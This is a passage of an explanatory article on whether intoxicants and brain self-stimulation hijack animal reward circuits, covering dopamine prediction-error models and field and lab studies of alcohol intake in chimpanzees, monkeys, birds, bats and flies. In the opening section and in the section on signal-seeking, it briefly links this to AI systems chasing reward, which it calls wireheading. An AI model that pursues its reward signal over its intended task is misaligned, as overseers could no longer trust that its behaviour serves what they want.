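# Reward-circuit hijacking in animals by intoxicants and brain self-stimulation

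## Fitness, reward signals and what counts as hijacking

Animals learn what to do partly through reward circuits, which are neurons that strengthen whatever the animal was doing just before it got food, warmth, sex or something else that helped its ancestors survive and breed. In mammals these circuits centre on midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine. Drugs, electrodes and light can activate the circuits directly. An animal may then keep working for the drug or the electrode while neglecting what the circuits evolved to secure, and many neuroscientists describe this as hijacking the brain. It is an open question whether animals much less capable than humans already chase reward at the expense of their fitness, and if so, how strongly and under what conditions. Fitness here means how many copies of its genes an animal contributes to later generations, including copies that relatives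 carry. This open question also interests people who study AI, who want to know whether weak systems will visibly chase reward before stronger ones become dangerous.

### Why a brain runs on rewards

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that natural selection would favor an animal that cared only about leaving descendants, provided it fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world. No animal comes close to that understanding. Mutation and selection can easily raise or lower sexual desire, but it is vastly harder for them to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and how that figure varies with the partner's age and health. The animal can't work such things out for itself either, because it would need far too many births to learn which nutrients make for healthy young, and many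 generations of plenty may pass before a famine.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels model this with an agent that can eat some food or leave it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, so it should eat whenever p is greater than q. But the agent sees only noisy signs of p and q, and it has to turn every sign into an estimate by the same rule, however reliable the sign is. It gets a utility of 1 for reproducing and a utility of y for the act of eating, with sweetness as an example of y. It therefore eats whenever y plus its estimate of p − q is above zero. If it interpreted the signs perfectly, the best y would be zero, and it would eat only because it understood that eating helps. When its interpretation is imperfect, the best y is nonzero, barring coincidence.

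The strength of a reward is therefore a poor guide to how much the rewarded thing helps the animal. The best y makes up only for the part of the benefit that the animal fails to grasp, and it matters only when the animal is nearly undecided. Something intensely pleasurable may have only modest value that animals tend to underrate.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reached a similar result by testing 3,240 ways of rewarding simulated agents. The agents learned by trial and error over 75,000 time steps in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Many of the reward schemes produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, 0.04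 where rewards could run from −1 to 1, and performance fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. Some agents were rewarded so much for not being thirsty that they kept themselves well watered but gained little fitness. Rewarding a proxy can therefore produce more fitness than rewarding fitness alone, but a badly set proxy can draw an agent away from fitness even without a drug or electrode.

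Singh and colleagues also stress that reward signals always arise inside the animal. Sugar becomes a reward only when some circuit in the animal responds to it. Anything else that makes the circuit respond in the same way will strengthen behaviour just as well, which makes hijacking possible.

### Learning from prediction error

The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned nothing about the second cue because they already fully expected the outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this effect, called blocking, with establishing that animals learn from the gap between what they expect and what they get.

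Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced for computers in the 1980s, turns the idea into arithmetic. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* sets out the quantity at its core, the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's current situation, s′ is its situation one step later, and r is the reward it receives on that step. V(s), the value of s, is the total reward the animal expects from s onward, with later rewards counting for less, and V(s′) is the same total from s′ onward. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of waiting. The error δ (delta) is the reward the animal received, plus the discounted reward it now expects, minus what it had expected. The animal learns by adding a fraction of δ to V(s) after each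 step.

A thirsty monkey hears a tone and, one step later, gets a drop of juice worth 1. Nothing follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0. The tone's value also starts at 0, because the monkey doesn't yet expect juice after it. The first drop therefore gives an error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If each error raises the tone's value by half the error's size, the value rises to 0.5. The second drop gives an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.75. The third gives an error of 0.25, and by the tenth the error is about 0.002, so the juice barely changes what the monkey expects.

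The error now occurs at the start of the tone. If tones come at unpredictable moments, the moment before a tone has a value close to 0, so with γ = 0.9 the start of the tone gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the experimenter withholds the juice after the tone, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Dopamine cells behave much like this. In the 1997 experiments by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague that Dudhabhate and Costa describe, 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change for a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to arrive. Later researchers showed that this firing can cause learning, because activating dopamine cells with light was enough to undo blocking in rats.

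If the juice is replaced with something that drives the dopamine cells directly and holds δ at 1 however well the animal predicts it, the value of the tone climbs by 0.5 every time and never settles. Dudhabhate and Costa mention this idea, addiction as an unbounded prediction error, among proposals still under heavy debate. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against its simplest form. The researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in mice with light that they had matched to the effect of a drop of water. Once an odour predicted the light, the dopamine response to the light shrank. The other learned changes were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water, so this is hardly decisive, but at natural strengths, prediction can still reduce the dopamine response to a direct trigger.

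Some findings don't fit the textbook account of dopamine. Dopamine can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully predicts, and it can support learning where there is no reward at all. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed about 94 pairings when trials were a minute apart and about nine when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups took about the same total time. The standard formula doesn't predict this. These disputes matter less for hijacking than for neuroscience, because researchers mostly agree that dopamine drives learning and disagree about what it encodes.

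### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* why they abandoned the idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Most researchers held this view in the 1980s, and many people still do. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can measure liking without making the animal work for anything. When Berridge's experiments removed 98 to 99% of the dopamine from the main regions that dopamine cells supply, rats would not eat, drink or pursue any other reward of their own accord. Yet they licked their lips normally when a sweet solution ran into their mouths, and they could still learn to find the taste disgusting. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more sign of liking it. Patients with Parkinson's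 disease, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Liking is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the motivation to get it, which cues can trigger. Robinson and Berridge hold that repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact in vulnerable individuals while liking stays flat or declines. Their account concerns how dopamine drives an animal's current behaviour, and the prediction-error account concerns how it changes later behaviour, so both could be right. Either way, an animal might work itself to exhaustion for something it does not enjoy, or enjoy something it would make no effort to get.

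The reward circuit also includes more than dopamine cells. James Olds and Peter Milner started the field by finding that a rat would work for electrical pulses to its own brain. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, argue that these pulses mainly activate other fibres, which are more excitable than those of dopamine cells, and that the two sets of signals join further along the circuit.

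### Appetite, false triggers and signal-seeking

Reward circuits are active in a monkey eating a ripe fig, a smoker lighting a cigarette and a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its midbrain, but the three are doing different things.

The monkey is pursuing a natural reward that usually helps. Such appetites can seem foolish, as when people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of temptation is useful. Because an animal rarely meets a famine, its belief that it can safely pass up food in front of it is less reliable than its belief that today's hunt is too dangerous. Even when an appetite does harm, as in overeating where food is abundant, the animal is still responding to the kind of thing the circuit evolved for.

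Smoking is the usual example of a false trigger, a substance or object that activates the reward circuit without providing a fitness benefit. *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* makes the classic argument that drugs that induce good feelings "give a false signal of a fitness benefit". Smokers want the cigarette and need not know or care about dopamine.

The claim that drugs are false triggers is less certain than it sounds. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, complain that most drug researchers treat it as a truism when it is an empirical hypothesis about evolution. Most popular drugs are plant toxins that evolved to stop animals from eating the plant, or close copies of those toxins. Animals have encountered such toxins for hundreds of millions of years, and some species, including fruit flies and sheep, consume toxins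 to fight disease. Nicotine kills parasitic worms. Smokers also control their dose with some precision, absorbing 0.5 to 2 mg per cigarette when 30 to 60 mg would kill an adult, and Hagen and colleagues suspect that an evolved mechanism regulates toxin intake. This is speculative, and nausea might explain the careful dosing just as well. But they are right that researchers need separate evidence that a drug reduces fitness.

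In signal-seeking, the animal represents the signal itself as a goal and pursues it. This is the nearest thing in animals to what AI researchers call wireheading. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*. Their rats learned that one sound came before sugar pellets and another before a one-second burst of light that fired their dopamine cells. Separately, the rats learned that one lever produced pellets and another produced the burst. The researchers then played the sounds with both levers available but delivering nothing. A rat that has a particular reward in mind should respond to each sound by pressing the matching lever.

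At 50 pulses per second, faster than the cells naturally fire, five rats did this for the stimulation, much as they did for food. At 20 pulses per second, close to a natural prediction error, six other rats did not. Those six had also failed to keep up their pressing when each burst required several presses, though they kept working for pellets that required the same number. In a further experiment, however, delivering the weaker burst along with an expected food reward led rats to learn about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored. The groups were small, but the near-natural signal shaped what the rats pursued without becoming much of a goal itself, while the unnaturally strong one did become a goal. Even then, Millard and colleagues describe what the rats represented as a sensory event, and a rat can want what the lever brings without any notion of a reward signal.

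### Three tests for hijacking

Activity in the reward circuit cannot tell these cases apart, since all of them involve it. What the animal gains and loses can. For any candidate one can ask:

1. Bypass: does the trigger set off the reward circuit without the usual benefit?
2. Displacement: does the animal give up food, safety or mating for it?
3. Fitness cost: does the behaviour lower the animal's fitness in the environment where it occurs?

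Hijacking in the full sense requires both bypass and a fitness cost. A calorie-free sweetener may bypass the benefit of sugar without measurable harm, and an animal that grows fat on real food incurs a fitness cost without any bypass. Bypass most likely leads to a fitness cost through displacement, which is much easier to observe than the number of offspring over a lifetime, but also easy to exaggerate. Hagen and colleagues note that laboratory studies rarely offer the animal any other reward, and that most animals choose sweetened water or company over the drug when experimenters offer them. An animal that presses a lever all day in a bare cage shows what its reward circuit can do, but not that anything similar happens in the wild.

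A liking for alcohol does not by itself pass any of these tests. A wild primate that prefers fruit with some alcohol in it gets fed by following the taste, because alcohol comes from the fermentation of sugar and has 7 calories per gram, compared with 4 for glucose. Robert Dudley's drunken-monkey hypothesis is that human attraction to alcohol descends from fruit-eating primates for whom it marked ripe, sugary food. On that view, the preference is an ordinary appetite working as it should. Choosing one bowl over another is little evidence of displacement, because the animal gives up only the other bowl. It is no evidence about fitness unless someone also tracks the animal's survival and its young. And since an animal can like something without wanting it, one that licks its lips at alcohol may not be willing to go far to find it.

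## How much alcohol wild animals take in

Dudley, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the drunken-monkey hypothesis in 2000. A monkey that could smell the alcohol that yeasts produce in ripening fruit might follow the scent upwind to a fruiting tree, use it to pick out the ripest fruit, and then eat more, as people tend to do after an aperitif. Over millions of years, natural selection would favour monkeys that liked the smell and taste of alcohol, and some of their human descendants would drink too much once people learned to brew.

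If so, alcohol should be common in wild fruit, and fruit-eating animals should consume it nearly every day and prefer fruit that contains it. *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* (Dudley and Maro, 2021) found plenty of evidence that low concentrations don't put animals off, but noted that nobody had tested whether wild primates use the smell of alcohol to find or choose fruit, or whether alcohol makes them eat more. Animals will eat fermented fruit whether they seek alcohol or merely tolerate it, but only those that seek it are candidates for hijacking.

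### Early objections

Levey (2004), in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Ethanol Production and Alcoholism*, compared the hypothesis with the published literature. Alcohol was common in wild fruit, but usually at very low concentrations, and fruit-eaters strongly preferred ripe fruit to rotting fruit, which may contain more alcohol. Levey suggested that people discovered alcohol while fermenting food to preserve it. Earlier exposure to small, harmless amounts might have prepared them to like it, or strong alcohol might have happened to affect their bodies in a way that made it addictive. The second possibility is much closer to hijacking than anything in Dudley's account.

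In *Ferment in the Family Tree* (2004), the anthropologist Katharine Milton argued that wild monkeys and apes avoid overripe fruit, so the smell of alcohol might repel them, and that they could get hardly any useful energy from the amounts involved. Rats and mice drink alcohol in patterns similar to humans', which suggests that a fruit-eating ancestry isn't needed to explain drinking. Her conference abstract, *Primate Frugivory and Ethanol Ingestion*, also lists some likely disadvantages: breaking down alcohol wastes energy, and alcohol reduces the absorption of nutrients and may harm a fetus.

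Sampling fruit cannot answer the objection about rats and mice, but the other objections depended on measurements that hardly anyone had made. Levey acknowledged that there were no data comparing the alcohol in ripe and rotting wild fruit, and Milton relied partly on questionnaires sent to primatologists. Dudley (2004), in *Ethanol, Fruit Ripening, and the Historical Origins of Human Alcoholism*, reported average alcohol concentrations of 0.9% in the ripe fruit of one tropical American palm and 4.5% in its overripe fruit, though later papers that Dudley co-wrote put the ripe figure at 0.5 or 0.6%. Two decades later, Dominy, Fannin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Fermented fruits*, as quoted by EarthSky, that the alcohol exposure of African apes was still "all but unknown". Primatologists seldom recorded whether an ape had picked a fruit from the tree or from the ground.

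### Alcohol in the fruit that chimpanzees eat

Shortly afterwards, *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees* (Maro, Sandel and colleagues, 2025) gave the first estimate of how much alcohol wild chimpanzees get from fruit. The team, which included Dudley, collected 499 ripe fruits of 20 species at Ngogo in Uganda and Taï in Côte d'Ivoire. They mostly took freshly fallen fruit from trees where chimpanzees were feeding, froze it at camp, and later mashed the pulp to measure its alcohol.

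Chimpanzees eat some fruit species far more than others, so the researchers weighted each species by its share of the chimpanzees' yearly feeding time. The weighted averages were 0.32% alcohol by weight at Ngogo and 0.31% at Taï. Plain averages across species are lower, at 0.29% and 0.18%, because the most-eaten fruit at each site was among the most alcoholic. At Ngogo this was a large fig with 0.41% alcohol, and at Taï it was the fruit of the tree *Parinari excelsa*, with 0.40%. This fits Dudley's hypothesis, but two fruits are too few to show whether chimpanzees are drawn to alcohol, sugar or large crops, and the second most-eaten fruit at Ngogo contained only 0.13% alcohol.

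The dose depends on how much a chimpanzee eats. A 35.9 kg female at Ngogo eats about 6,020 g of food a day, of which 71% is fruit, or 4,274 g. For that female:

- 4,274 g of fruit × 0.32% ≈ 13.6 g of alcohol a day (the percentage is rounded)
- 13.6 g ÷ 35.9 kg ≈ 0.38 g per kg of body weight
- 0.38 g per kg × 70 kg ≈ 26.5 g for a 70 kg person, or about 2.6 standard drinks of 10 g each

The corresponding figures for Ngogo males and for both sexes at Taï are 2.2 to 2.4 drinks. Across the two sites, a chimpanzee takes in about 14 g of alcohol a day. The figure of 2.6 drinks for Ngogo females is equivalent to 1.9 American standard drinks, which contain 14 g each.

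Maro and colleagues took food intake, diet and body weight from earlier publications rather than weighing what these chimpanzees ate, and their result is sensitive to those figures. The female's assumed intake of 4,274 g is about 12% of her body weight, but Dudley told Berkeley writer Robert Sanders that chimpanzees eat 5 to 10% of their weight in ripe fruit each day. At 5 to 10%, her dose would be equivalent to 1.1 to 2.2 drinks.

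The alcohol measurements are also uncertain. The researchers used a different main method in each field season: a vapour sensor, then a portable gas chromatograph, then a colour-changing chemical kit. The chromatograph failed in the humidity at Taï, so they could compare only the other two. On 51 fruits of one species, the sensor and the kit gave similar averages, but their rankings of the fruits by alcohol content matched poorly. On five *Parinari* fruits, the kit gave 0.46% and the sensor 0.19%. Five fruits are too few to show which was right, but *Parinari* contributes most of the Taï average, and most of its measurements came from the kit. If the sensor was right, the average at Taï would be closer to 0.2%.

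The fruit tested in the laboratory may also be a biased sample, because chimpanzees probably eat the most desirable fruit first and leave the rest for researchers to collect. If chimpanzees like alcohol, the estimate of their intake is too low, and if they avoid it, the estimate is too high.

Dudley and Maro describe the likely intake at Ngogo as below the level that causes drunkenness. Chimpanzees spend nearly half their active time feeding, so they take in alcohol gradually. A binge might be different, since Maro and colleagues estimate that about 75 ripe figs in one sitting would supply 10 g of alcohol. For the 35.9 kg female, that is like two drinks for a person, but nobody knows how it would affect a chimpanzee. Milton's objection about energy holds up fairly well, because the Ngogo female's 13.6 g of alcohol supplies about 95 calories, roughly as much as a banana.

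### Testing chimpanzee urine

Maro went back to Ngogo in August 2025 to look for more direct evidence. The liver turns a little of any alcohol into ethyl glucuronide, which stays in human urine for two or three days and can be detected with cheap test strips. For *Urinary concentrations of a direct ethanol metabolite* (2026), Maro, Byrne and colleagues used pipettes to collect 20 urine samples from the leaf litter, left by 19 chimpanzees, and tested them. Seventeen samples exceeded 300 nanograms per millilitre. The researchers had enough strips of a second kind to retest eleven of these at 500 nanograms per millilitre, a level that rules out accidental exposure in people, and ten exceeded it.

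*Towards a wild fermentation ecology* (Maro, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this study, lists the results for each animal. An adult male named Wes tested positive on 18 August and negative four days later, so even chimpanzees living on fruit don't always test positive.

These results are puzzling. The chimpanzees were eating almost nothing but star apples, and 88 star apples averaged 0.09% alcohol. At that strength, 4,274 g of fruit contains less than 4 g of alcohol, equivalent to about three-quarters of a drink for a 70 kg person. Yet in an earlier study, only two of twelve people given one or two drinks each exceeded 500 nanograms a day later.

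The chimpanzees may have eaten more than 4,274 g, or picked star apples containing more alcohol than the ones the researchers picked. But the comparison with people is also unfair, because the human volunteers had stopped drinking 24 hours earlier, while the chimpanzees were still feeding, and because the researchers at Ngogo did not correct for how concentrated each animal's urine was. With that correction, none of the twelve people exceeded the threshold. Maro points out that slow eating, and perhaps faster breakdown of alcohol, should keep chimpanzees' readings down, which would mean they had consumed more than the results indicate. Even if so, the strips are much better evidence that chimpanzees absorb alcohol from fruit than of how much they absorb.

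### Spider monkeys and nectar drinkers

Spider monkeys in Panama eat fruit with a higher alcohol content. For *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)* (2022), Campbell, Maro and colleagues followed monkeys on Barro Colorado Island during the 2013 hogplum fruiting season and collected fruit the monkeys dropped. The pulp typically contained 1 to 2% alcohol. Five of six urine samples contained both alcohol by-products the team tested for, and three had more than 500 nanograms of ethyl glucuronide per millilitre.

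The dropped fruit also gives a rough idea of what the monkeys chose. The 28 hogplums they had rejected outright averaged 1.55% alcohol, compared with 1.19% in the 68 from which they had eaten about a quarter. If anything, the monkeys rejected the more alcoholic fruit, as Milton might have expected. But this evidence is weak because the researchers could not test fruit that a monkey had eaten completely, some of the rejected fruit may just have come loose, and the alcohol estimates were typically off by nearly 0.6 percentage points. The monkeys still ate fruit with more than 1% alcohol, so they clearly don't find that level very repellent.

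The drunken-monkey hypothesis requires alcohol to be a sign of sugar. Sweeter hogplums did contain more alcohol, but sugar accounted for only about 10% of the variation. A monkey would therefore learn little from the alcohol about which of two hogplums was sweeter, although the smell could still lead it to the tree.

Some nectar drinkers take much larger doses than chimpanzees do. *Chronic intake of fermented floral nectar by wild treeshrews* (Wiens, Zitzmann and colleagues, 2008) describes how pen-tailed tree shrews, which are small nocturnal mammals, regularly drink fermented nectar from the flowers of Malaysia's bertam palm. *Drinking and Flying* (Orbach, Veselka and colleagues, 2010) reports that they often take in more than 1.4 g of alcohol per kg of body weight without any sign of intoxication. The same dose for a 70 kg person would be nearly ten standard drinks. The tree shrews absorb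 at least some of the alcohol, because their hair contains high levels of ethyl glucuronide, which the body makes from alcohol.

Slow lorises, small nocturnal primates, drink from the same palm. Its nectar accounted for 41% of feeding observations of lorises in one part of Malaysia (Gochman, Brown and Dominy, 2016, *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate*). The nectar averages 0.6% alcohol and can reach 3.8%, but the lorises are unlikely to get drunk on what they consume in a night.

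Natural alcohol concentrations are usually low, as the early critics said, but they can also add up for an animal that eats or drinks enough. Maro tested 147 nectar samples from 29 plant species in Berkeley's botanical garden and found alcohol in 48% of them. The positive samples averaged only 0.016% alcohol, but pollinators such as hummingbirds can drink up to 192% of their own weight in nectar a day. Maro estimates that, relative to body size, their intake matches that of a person who has one or two drinks a day.

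### Palm wine and shared breadfruit

At Bossou, in Guinea, wild chimpanzees take stronger alcohol from people. Villagers tap raffia palms high in the crown and leave plastic containers there to collect the sap, which ferments quickly. The chimpanzees crush leaves into a sponge, dip it in the sap and suck out the liquid. *Tools to tipple* (Hockings, Bryson-Morrison and colleagues, 2015) reports that the sap averaged 3.1% alcohol by volume, with a maximum of 6.9%, and estimates that an adult drank about a litre at a time. The largest estimate for one animal was 85 ml of pure alcohol, or nearly seven standard drinks, without adjusting for a chimpanzee's smaller body.

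The estimates assume 10 ml per dip, a figure from earlier research on chimpanzees drinking water. Some of the chimpanzees that drank alcohol behaved as if drunk, and some lay down to rest straight after drinking, but observers rarely recorded how they had behaved beforehand.

At Bossou, which seems the most promising place to look for problem drinking in wild apes, researchers recorded only 51 instances over 17 years of a chimpanzee drinking fermented palm sap. One male accounted for 14 of them, and half of the 26 chimpanzees old enough to make their own drinking sponges were never seen drinking. These records don't suggest that the chimpanzees abandon everything else for alcohol. But they might have drunk more if they could, because raffia palms are scarce where they spend most of their time and villagers empty the sap containers twice a day. They may also be drawn to the sap's nutrients,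 since it is about 10% sugar and contains vitamins and minerals. Hockings and colleagues suggest offering chimpanzees fermented and unfermented sap to find out whether alcohol is part of the attraction.

In Guinea-Bissau, motion-activated cameras filmed chimpanzees sharing fermented African breadfruit on ten occasions. The strongest fruit contained the equivalent of 0.61% alcohol by volume, according to the University of Exeter, whose researchers led the study. They think the chimpanzees were unlikely to get drunk. Seventeen chimpanzees took part, and 90% of the shared fruits contained alcohol, according to the paper as quoted by the Star-Telegram. Hockings, who also worked on this study, has suggested that the sharing might be an early form of feasting. The 90% figure would be evidence of a taste for alcohol only if the breadfruit that chimpanzees ignored or did not share contained alcohol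 less often.

### Birds that crash after eating old fruit

The clearest wild cases of harm come from birds. Over two days in March 1974, 16 Bohemian waxwings and a pine grosbeak died after flying into the windows and wall of a hospital in Dauphin, Manitoba. They had come from a crab apple tree 7.5 m away, where the previous summer's apples still hung and smelled of fermentation. *Alcohol Intoxication Contributing to Mortality in Bohemian Waxwings and a Pine Grosbeak* (Stephen and Walley, 2000) reports that a pooled sample of a few drops of blood from each bird contained 73 mg of alcohol per 100 ml, just under the 80 mg at which driving becomes illegal in Canada. The pulp in the birds' gizzards was 3.1% alcohol.

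*Suspected Ethanol Toxicosis in Two Wild Cedar Waxwings* (Fitzgerald, Sullivan and Everson, 1990) describes birds from a group that fell off a roof after eating hawthorn fruit left over from the winter. Their livers contained 238 and 989 parts per million of alcohol, and the veterinarians concluded that the birds had bled to death after a drunken fall. Northern Woodlands also mentions a 2012 study of six flocks of waxwings that died flying into windows, fences and other objects.

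Alcohol probably contributed to at least some of these deaths, but this is hard to prove. Sober birds also fly into windows, and Stephen and Walley had no blood samples from birds that fed at the same tree and flew off safely. Paul Duff, a British government veterinary scientist, told National Geographic (2014) that there is no routine test for alcohol poisoning in animals, and that alcohol can disappear quickly and leaves no characteristic damage. In 2011 Duff helped investigate the deaths of 12 blackbirds at a primary school in Cumbria, England. The birds appeared to have eaten fermenting rowan berries, but only one of three tissue samples contained much alcohol. Live Science's *Drunk on Fermented Berries, Birds Drop Dead* reports that the investigators could not prove that alcohol had killed the birds.

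Berries can poison birds in other ways. The University of Georgia's *Toxicity Due to Nandina domestica in Cedar Waxwings (Bombycilla cedrorum)* describes dead waxwings with bleeding in their lungs and chests and only the berries of an ornamental shrub in their guts. The pathologists attributed the deaths to cyanide, which the berries can release.

Such deaths also seem to be rare. Stephen and Walley had heard of no other waxwing deaths near Dauphin in the following 25 years. According to Northern Woodlands, waxwings break down alcohol faster than finches and starlings, and their livers make up nearly 5% of their body weight, compared with just under 3% in those birds. Waxwings usually eat fermented berries without ill effects.

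Even if alcohol caused every one of these crashes, the deaths would look like accidental poisoning rather than hijacking. Dying young reduces a bird's fitness, but a waxwing in March eats old fruit because it needs food and may find little else. Nobody has shown that the alcohol attracted the birds, or that it activated their reward circuits and made them eat more than they otherwise would have.

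### Motive and net cost

The research does not show that wild chimpanzees like alcohol, despite the Smithsonian Magazine headline *Wild chimpanzees love to eat boozy fruit*. Maro has no doubt that fruit and nectar eaters regularly consume alcohol, but writes that it "remains to be shown" whether they prefer it or just can't avoid it. Dudley told Sanders that if chimpanzees pick ripe fruit at random, the estimate of 14 g a day is their average intake, whether or not they like alcohol. If they choose riper or sweeter fruit, they probably take in more, though not necessarily because they want the alcohol.

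The molecular ecologist Matthew Carrigan, quoted in Popular Science's *‘Drunk’ animals might be more common*, thinks that animals want the calories and not the drunkenness. The field evidence fits this view well, but it would also fit a mild liking for alcohol. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the alcohol content of the fruit that animals eat with that of equally sugary fruit they leave, or control the alcohol directly, which is far easier in captivity.

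The effect on fitness is even less clear. Dudley and Maro expect small doses to be good for animals that evolved with them, because fruit flies live longer and produce more young in air with a little alcohol vapour than in air with none. Milton's list of costs suggests the opposite. Neither side has data from wild animals whose diets contain different amounts of alcohol. Dudley and Maro propose banding individual hummingbirds and following them through their lives at sites where nectar ferments to different degrees. Even if such a study showed that alcohol does some harm, an animal could still be better off eating the food that contains it. To avoid all alcohol, a chimpanzee at Ngogo would have to turn down much of the crop of figs, the fruit it spends the most time eating.

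## Feeding tests and genetic evidence on attraction to intoxicants

Researchers can offer a captive animal the same food with and without alcohol and record which it takes. The choice depends on the species, the strength of the alcohol and, at least in monkeys, the individual.

### Aye-ayes, bats and hummingbirds

Aye-ayes are nocturnal lemurs from Madagascar that use a long, thin middle finger to draw nectar out of flowers. In *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate*, researchers offered two captive aye-ayes five cups. One held tap water, and the others held 14% sugar water with 0, 1, 3 or 5% alcohol. The researchers shuffled the cups before each trial and recorded the animals' behaviour without knowing which cup was which. Over 15 trials each, the aye-ayes took more from the two stronger drinks than from the two weaker ones. A slow loris also preferred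 the stronger drinks in five trials with up to 4% alcohol, though the preference was statistically clear only when the researchers pooled the stronger cups and compared them with the weaker ones.

The aye-ayes also kept dipping their fingers into the stronger cups after emptying them. The researchers describe this as compulsive and take it as a sign of craving, which would be "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense. But an animal might do the same for the last drops of any favourite food, and the 5% drink was almost as sweet as the alcohol-free drink and had roughly 45% more calories, counting the alcohol. The test did not include an alcohol-free drink with as many calories, so it can't show whether the alcohol or the energy attracted the aye-ayes. In tests that Campbell and colleagues cite, captive spider monkeys preferred sugar water with alcohol to the same sugar water without it, but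 a strong enough sugar solution overrode the preference.

Egyptian fruit bats, by contrast, avoid food with more than 1% alcohol and eat less when their food contains 1 or 2%, according to *The Possible Roles of Ethanol in the Relationship Between Plants and Frugivores* (Sánchez, Korine and colleagues, including Dudley, 2004). Alcohol below 1% doesn't affect which food they choose. The ripe fruit they eat contains about 0.1 to 0.7%, while overripe fruit typically contains the higher concentrations they avoid.

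Egyptian fruit bats have good reason to avoid alcohol-rich food. In *Ethanol ingestion affects flight performance and echolocation in Egyptian fruit bats* (2010), bats that ate it flew significantly more slowly along an indoor corridor, and their echolocation calls changed. They also clear alcohol slowly. In *Sugars are complementary resources to ethanol*, researchers gave bats about 0.13 g of alcohol per kg of body weight, a little under one standard drink for a 70 kg person. After 130 minutes, the bats' breath still contained far more alcohol than normal, while starlings in another study had eliminated more than 20 times that dose within the same time. Fruit and nectar bats from the Americas seem to tolerate alcohol better. *Drinking and Flying* found no change in their flight or echolocation after they drank sugar water with 1.5% alcohol.

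Hummingbirds also seem to tolerate only a limited amount of alcohol. In *Hummingbird ingestion of low-concentration ethanol within artificial nectar*, they drank nectar with 1% alcohol as readily as nectar with none, but drank less at 2%. If alcohol had hijacked their reward circuits, they should not have lost interest just as the dose became dangerous. The bats and hummingbirds treat alcohol as a minor feature of their food and tolerate it up to a point.

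### Monkeys that drink until they pass out

*Voluntary consumption of beverage alcohol by vervet monkeys* (1990) describes an experiment in which 196 feral vervets could choose between 3% sugar water and the same drink with alcohol. Seventeen per cent preferred the alcoholic drink and drank appreciable amounts of it. These monkeys drank more over time and accepted stronger drinks, and retests over three years gave stable results. Some occasionally drank until they lost coordination or passed out. When the researchers abruptly took the alcohol away, monkeys trembled, paced and became more aggressive.

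Palmour and Ervin, in *Alcohol consumption in vervet monkeys* (1998), describe further tests on more than 600 vervets from a colony on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. About 20% of vervets living in groups drank more than 8 g of alcohol per kg of body weight a day, and nearly 80% drank smaller amounts. A dose of 8 g per kg is about 20 times the estimate for a female chimpanzee at Ngogo, and would be 56 standard drinks for a 70 kg person. They distinguish binge drinkers, heavy steady drinkers, moderate drinkers and avoiders. The binge drinkers drank quickly until they were drunk or comatose, sometimes more than once in a day.

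Other primates also vary in how much they drink, but less so. *Primates in Alcohol Research* estimates that only 10 to 20% of primates not subjected to stress by researchers will regularly drink past the American legal limit for drivers, even when the drink tastes good. *Who Is at Risk?* describes macaques that lived alone with access to alcohol for 22 hours a day. Over a year, the heaviest-drinking fifth consumed about 30% of the alcohol and the lightest-drinking fifth 10%. By comparison, about a fifth of American adults who drink account for some 80% of the alcohol sold.

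The heavy-drinking vervets are the best candidates for hijacking so far. They had a sweet alternative within reach, and they drank far more than any benefit to feeding could plausibly explain. Drinking may also have displaced social behavior, because the vervets spent less time on friendly contact with one another when they had alcohol. But the researchers supplied unlimited alcohol, typically at 10%, more than twice the strength of the strongest bertam palm nectar. They also did not measure survival or breeding, so the fitness cost is only a reasonable guess. Most vervets given the same opportunity drank moderately or hardly at all.

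### Do rejected flies drink to cope?

Fruit flies mate and lay eggs on rotting fruit, so they encounter alcohol all their lives. In *Sexual Deprivation Increases Ethanol Intake in Drosophila*, Shohat-Ophir and colleagues (2012) tested whether a male's sexual experience affects how much alcohol he drinks. For four days, some males spent three one-hour sessions a day with already-mated females, which rejected them. Others spent six hours a day with plenty of receptive females. The flies then fed from fine tubes of liquid food, some of which contained 15% alcohol. The rejected males had a consistently stronger preference for the food with alcohol.

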